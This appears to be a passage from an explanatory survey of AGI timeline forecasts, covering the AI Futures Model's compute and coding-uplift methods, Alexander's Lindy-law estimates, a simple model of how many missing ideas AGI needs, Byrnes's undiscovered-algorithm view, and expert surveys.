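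Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) still uses effective compute but no longer bases the requirement on the brain. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend to the length they think an Automated Coder would need, then convert that length into effective compute.

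The model then simulates what happens as AI speeds up its own development. Coding improves first, which lets a company run experiments faster. The next stage depends on research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn from the results. Once AI matches the best human researchers at this, people are no longer needed for the research. The model's first requirement is therefore much narrower than Cotra's, because AI only has to be able to help find whatever is still missing, rather than do everything a person can.

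The forecast therefore depends heavily on how the time-horizon trend continues. Kokotajlo expects each doubling to be easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. In a simplified version, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. With constant four-month doublings, it would be only about a thousand times longer by then. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the setting for this effect could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33.

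### Where a failed paradigm fits in

The model mostly leaves out whether the current paradigm can reach AGI at all. The AI Futures Project lists this among the questions forecasters have to settle by intuition. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland run the model with their own settings, then adjust the results by hand for what it omits.

In the December 2025 version, Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of deep learning, because developers had overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He made an exception for continual learning and data efficiency, where he said he would not be very surprised if progress so far had covered only a small part of the distance to human level. He also thought human level on both might be only a few years away.

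More importantly, he wasn't sure that AI needs either of them to automate AI research. Regular retraining, a large store of files and quickly built training tasks might substitute well enough to speed up research a great deal, and AI would then help find the new paradigm. So a missing idea pushes back his forecast date only if AI needs it to automate the search for ideas.

He considered modeling paradigm changes more explicitly, by giving a new paradigm some chance each year of changing the slope of the trend, but left this as an open question. Instead, he widened the range of dates. He gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a shortage of good data. He moved the date by which he was 90% confident from 2062 to 2085. A failure of the current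 paradigm would lead to such late dates, but Lifland's adjustment covers any kind of error, so we can't infer from it how likely he thinks that failure is.

Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder has since moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports. In its next update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One extends the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters trust most, extends coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. In its simplest form, this method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

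months = T · log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were that present uplift is 2, that AI counts as an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20, and that the doubling time is five months. These values put an Automated Coder about 21 months away. If present uplift is 4, the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, the wait falls to 13 months. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait is about 44 months. This uncertainty is large, but much smaller than the 21-year range that METR found for the time-horizon method.

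All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the settings for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. Time horizons, uplift and revenue have also all grown because language models have improved, so if that progress stalls, all three trends will probably flatten.

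The forecasters' adjustments partly reflect this. A third member of the project found that the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considered this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. These forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, without governments slowing it.

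## Forecasts that assume one or more missing ideas

If transformative AI needs an idea that no amount of compute can replace, its arrival date depends on when somebody has that idea, which a forecast based on compute can't predict. People who expect the current paradigm to fail often conclude that AGI is decades away, but they also need an argument about how long it takes to find such ideas.

### Alexander's family tree

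In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, posted on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and asks how new the next paradigm has to be. He lists the main discoveries behind today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024.

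Alexander treats the list as a family tree and asks where AGI will branch off. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. LeCun thinks the field went wrong at language models, while Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. In an earlier argument with Alexander, Marcus answered the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* with "Probably so." Alexander now adds that even if Marcus is right, the missing idea may be no bigger than the transformer or deep learning.

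To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. His figures fit the formula

P(next discovery within t years) = t / (T + t)

where T is the number of years since the last discovery of that size. The table gives his figures for the transformer and deep learning, and applies the same formula to the multilayer perceptron.

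| Last discovery of that size | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multilayer perceptron | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Somebody who thinks AGI needs another idea as big as deep learning should still put a 25% chance on that idea being found within about five years. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to be enough think AGI will arrive at roughly the same time.

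The argument shows that an early date is possible even if something is missing, but it doesn't make a late date unlikely. By the same formula, there is a one in four chance that the next idea the size of deep learning is more than 48 years away. The answer also depends on where AGI branches off, which the critics disagree about. Lindy's law estimates when the next discovery of a given size will come, which may not be the one AGI needs.

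Alexander considers two reasons the wait might be longer. The first is that researchers may already have made the easy discoveries. He replies that growing fields attract more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI will increasingly help them. The second reason is that a new idea might take years to pay off. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist.

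He also expects AI companies to avoid risky new paradigms for as long as scaling keeps working. If it stops, he predicts a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, before progress resumes. This has some historical support. Backpropagation was well known more than twenty years before deep learning took off, and attention was already in use before the transformer. But both of these proposals worked, and nobody knows whether the necessary proposal exists this time.

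Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had already criticised this kind of reasoning in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He calls it an accounting mistake to argue that AGI requires no further discoveries because, with so many researchers trying, somebody will supply the missing understanding. He also warns against thinking that AGI needs only some X, such as memory or self-play, and that researchers nearly have it because a version of X exists. AlphaZero's self-play succeeded, but the competition that drove evolution and the play that children learn from contain much more structure than a program playing against a copy of itself.

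Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* describes seven ways transformative AI could arrive by 2035, two of which depend on a new approach. It argues that having so many routes makes an early date more plausible, which is true only to the extent that the routes can fail separately. The five routes that don't depend on a new approach depend on more compute or on AI improving AI, so one missing idea could block several of them together.

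### A simple model of arriving ideas

Suppose useful ideas arrive at random at an average rate of r per year, and one arrival makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting at least k ideas within t years is

P = 1 − Σ e^(−rt) · (rt)^i / i!

where the sum runs over i from 0 to k − 1, and so adds up the chances of getting too few. With an average of one idea every five years, rt is 2 over ten years. The chance that no idea arrives is e^(−2), or 13.5%, and the chance of exactly one is 27.1%. If AGI needs two ideas, the chance of having enough is therefore 59%.

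The next table shows the chance of having enough ideas within ten years, first with these settings and then changing one at a time.

| Ideas needed | Constant rate | Rate grows 10% a year | AI doubles the rate | Last idea takes 5 years to mature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 96% | 98% | 63% |
| Two | 59% | 85% | 91% | 26% |
| Three | 32% | 65% | 76% | 8% |
| Four | 14% | 43% | 57% | 2% |

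The rate of one idea every five years is only illustrative. Alexander's list has three discoveries in the 16 years since deep learning, which is close to that rate, but the whole list has six in about 70 years, or roughly one every 12 years. At that slower rate, the chance falls to 57% if AGI needs one idea and 20% if it needs two. Nobody can measure the true rate, partly because nobody knows which past discoveries were as difficult as the missing ones.

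The second set of figures assumes that research effort grows by 10% a year and that ideas arrive in proportion to it. Benson-Tilsen doubts that ideas keep pace with effort. He argues that some insights have to come before others, so adding people barely speeds up the sequence, and that many of the new researchers are applying and scaling up existing ideas. If he's right, the first set may be more accurate even in a fast-growing field.

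AI could raise the rate much more, provided it can help with this kind of discovery. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a sceptical view that a new paradigm requires creative leaps current systems can't reliably make, so people have to make them. In that case, AI speeds up the experiments but not the thinking behind them. Timing also matters, because the chance of finding three ideas within the decade falls from 76% to 58% if AI doubles the rate only after five years instead of immediately.

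The time an idea takes to mature can delay transformative AI as much as the need to find it. If the last idea takes five years to mature, researchers have only the first five years of a ten-year forecast to find everything. The delay is longer if each idea has to mature before anyone can find the next, because two five-year ideas would then take at least ten years, however quickly people had them. Alexander's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that a new idea could go straight into existing data centres.

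Forecasters are usually unsure how many ideas are missing, so they have to average over the possibilities. Someone who thinks one, two, three and four are equally likely gets a 48% chance of all the missing ideas being found within ten years. Benson-Tilsen suggests a similar model, a mixture of Erlang distributions (the waiting times for the first, second, third and later arrivals) adjusted for how many people do original research. Such a model is useful for checking whether someone's views are consistent, but its forecasts are no more reliable than the guesses about how many ideas are missing and how quickly researchers find them.

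### Byrnes and the undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes's view falls outside the range between Shorty and Longs. He agrees with Shorty that the learning part of the brain starts out with little built in, but he doesn't think engineers have found its learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he calls the missing piece a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and expects that language models will never have it, whatever developers add to them.

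On this view, AI developers have had enough compute for years. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could train from random weights with a thousandth of the compute used for a leading language model in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 took. One gaming graphics card could do that much computation, though it might take many months.

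Byrnes also thinks very little work would remain once the new paradigm was doing impressive things that language models can't. He guesses it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from there to superintelligence, which he defines roughly as working things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for a similar step. In calendar time, Byrnes expects the step to take at most two years, and perhaps no time at all if a single training run goes all the way to superintelligence. These figures exclude the work of getting the paradigm to that point, which he expects to be most of the total.

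His reason is that a language model gets its abilities by imitating people, which gives quick results but makes it unclear how to go much further. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, so any obstacle serious enough to keep it from superintelligence would probably also have kept it from doing anything impressive. Once it reached human level, developers could add neurons, run it faster, make copies, and use any remaining tricks from the roughly 100,000 papers about the brain.

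An obvious objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes answered with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which had remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize, and pointed out that even an elegant proof can take a very long time to find. A mathematician has since proved the hypothesis with the help of a language model, which fits his claim that a hard problem can stay open for generations and then be solved. But Byrnes also expected language models to be no more than ordinary research tools, like search engines or programming libraries, in the search for the next paradigm, and the proof makes that less convincing.

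He says AGI will "probably" take 5 to 25 years, which from mid-2025 means 2030 to 2050, and adds that nobody really knows. Under five years seems too soon to him given where researchers are now. He won't rule out five, because language models went from nothing to GPT-4 in about that time, even though developers also had to build the data centres and train the experts. Nor does he rule out 25, since simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time.

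Most of the replies to the essay express doubt about how suddenly the new paradigm would arrive. One commenter expects a clumsy early version first, which developers would combine with language models and run on enormous amounts of compute. This version could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The commenter points out that language models also have a simple core, which could be explained in a 30-page guide, but still took years to develop. Even AlphaGo Zero's results suggest that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

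Another commenter argues that natural selection improves brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm may combine something like 20 separate innovations. Researchers might find a few, get a weak AGI, and then need a long time to find the rest. Byrnes answers that language-model developers already use the parts of the brain's method that they could copy separately, but lack the cortex's own algorithm. A third commenter says engineers don't have to find the parts in the order evolution did. If they copy a steam engine piece by piece, for example, it may not run until they add the last piece.

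One commenter doubts that there is any such secret, noting that several very different architectures now match transformers without clearly beating them. This suggests that the limit lies elsewhere, probably in scale. It's reasonable evidence about the architectures people have tried, but they all learn from text in much the same way, and Byrnes proposes a different way of learning.

One commenter in the discussion saw no compelling reason to expect a better paradigm within ten years if language models stall, since neuroscientists have looked for the brain's algorithm for a long time. Another replied that a training run with as much computation as a human lifetime now costs about $200,000 and should cost $30,000 in five years, so researchers can test far more ideas at that scale. The second commenter put the chance of AGI over the next decade at about 20% if progress stalls. Alexander's use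 of Lindy's law gives a 53% chance of another transformer-sized idea in ten years, and 38% for one the size of deep learning. In the simple model, 20% corresponds to a single missing idea of a kind that arrives about once every 45 years. So even people who agree that cheap compute helps can disagree widely about how often missing ideas arrive.

### What individual forecasters expect

In a 2023 TED talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that superintelligence would take zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers. In the simple model, needing zero means no wait for ideas, while needing two leaves a 41% chance that at least one is still missing after ten years.

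Benson-Tilsen's forecast is the most detailed of those that assume missing ideas, although he stresses that he made up the numbers. He defines AGI as a system that affects the world as humanity does, by discovering how to work things out and then using what it learns to build powerful things. In 2023, he gave this a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years, with a median around 2075. He thinks extrapolating from growing compute works only if every necessary input is growing, and he sees little growth in original thinking about intelligence. The reasoning models and the mathematical results of 2026 have since given him a reason to move his dates earlier.

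Fortune (2025) reports LeCun's view that developers won't reach human-level AI merely by making language models bigger, though he doesn't say how many ideas are missing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman don't expect to have to wait for a new paradigm. Amodei told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI would reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years (Fortune, 2026), and Altman has said that AI is already starting to pass human-level AGI.

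Two research leaders at Google DeepMind have also given early dates. Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg defines minimal AGI as a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

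| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Target | Missing ideas | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen | 2023 | AGI that affects the world as humanity does | Probably some, number unknown | Median about 2075 |
| Yudkowsky | 2023 | Superintelligence | Zero to two the size of transformers | – |
| LeCun | 2025 | Human-level AI | More than scaling language models | – |
| Byrnes | 2025 | Superintelligence | A new learning algorithm | Probably 5–25 years |
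| Amodei | January 2026 | "Nobel-level" research in several fields | None | Within two years |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | – | Two to three years |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | – | 65% before 2028 |

These targets are so different that some of the forecasts could be right at the same time. A system in 2027 could do everything a typical person can do at a desk and still be unable to found a new science, which is closer to Benson-Tilsen's target.

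Legg made his 65% forecast about 13 months before the end of 2027. Under the simple model, if exactly one idea were missing and such ideas came every five years on average, the chance of finding it by then would be about 20%. His forecast therefore makes sense only if he thinks that probably nothing essential is missing, that somebody has already found the missing idea, or that ideas now arrive much faster.

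Past accuracy doesn't show which group to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted 2025's progress about as well as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### What surveys of experts asked

The most widely quoted survey on missing ideas comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. More than 60% thought a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be largely symbolic.

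AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% chose embodied AI, for example. The 76% may therefore come from far fewer than 475 people, perhaps those with the strongest opinions. The wording is also ambiguous, because respondents might disagree about whether reinforcement training or a better memory is a new approach or a way of scaling up a current one.

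Even taken at face value, the survey answer doesn't imply a date, because someone who thinks AGI needs one more idea and someone who thinks it needs ten would both answer "unlikely". The survey also came out in early 2025, before most of the progress that has weakened the case against current methods.

AI safety researchers seem to think very differently. Byrnes guesses that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as on a continuous path to superintelligence. He adds that many of them admit, if asked, that important changes may come first, but answer every other question as if none will. If his guess, which isn't based on a survey, is even roughly right, the two communities disagree about whether language models are on that path, as well as about the date.

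A more recent expert assessment, from a study panel rather than a poll, matches the academics' view. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the November 2026 report of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI concluded that scaling is hitting limits. This conclusion is compatible with continued rapid progress, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models improved without enormous training runs.

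The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts from a survey held in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, had a median of 2047.

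Combining the 80% and the 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The simple model gives about the same chance if AGI needs four or five more ideas. But the experts may have had other reasons for late dates, such as the cost limit, the requirement that AI succeed in every occupation, or the time a panel takes to agree. The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary gives no figures for the answers, so we can't tell how many experts think an idea is missing.

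The panel has tended to underestimate AI progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. An Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports an earlier forecast that bears more directly on whether AI can help find missing ideas. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved about a year after that forecast.
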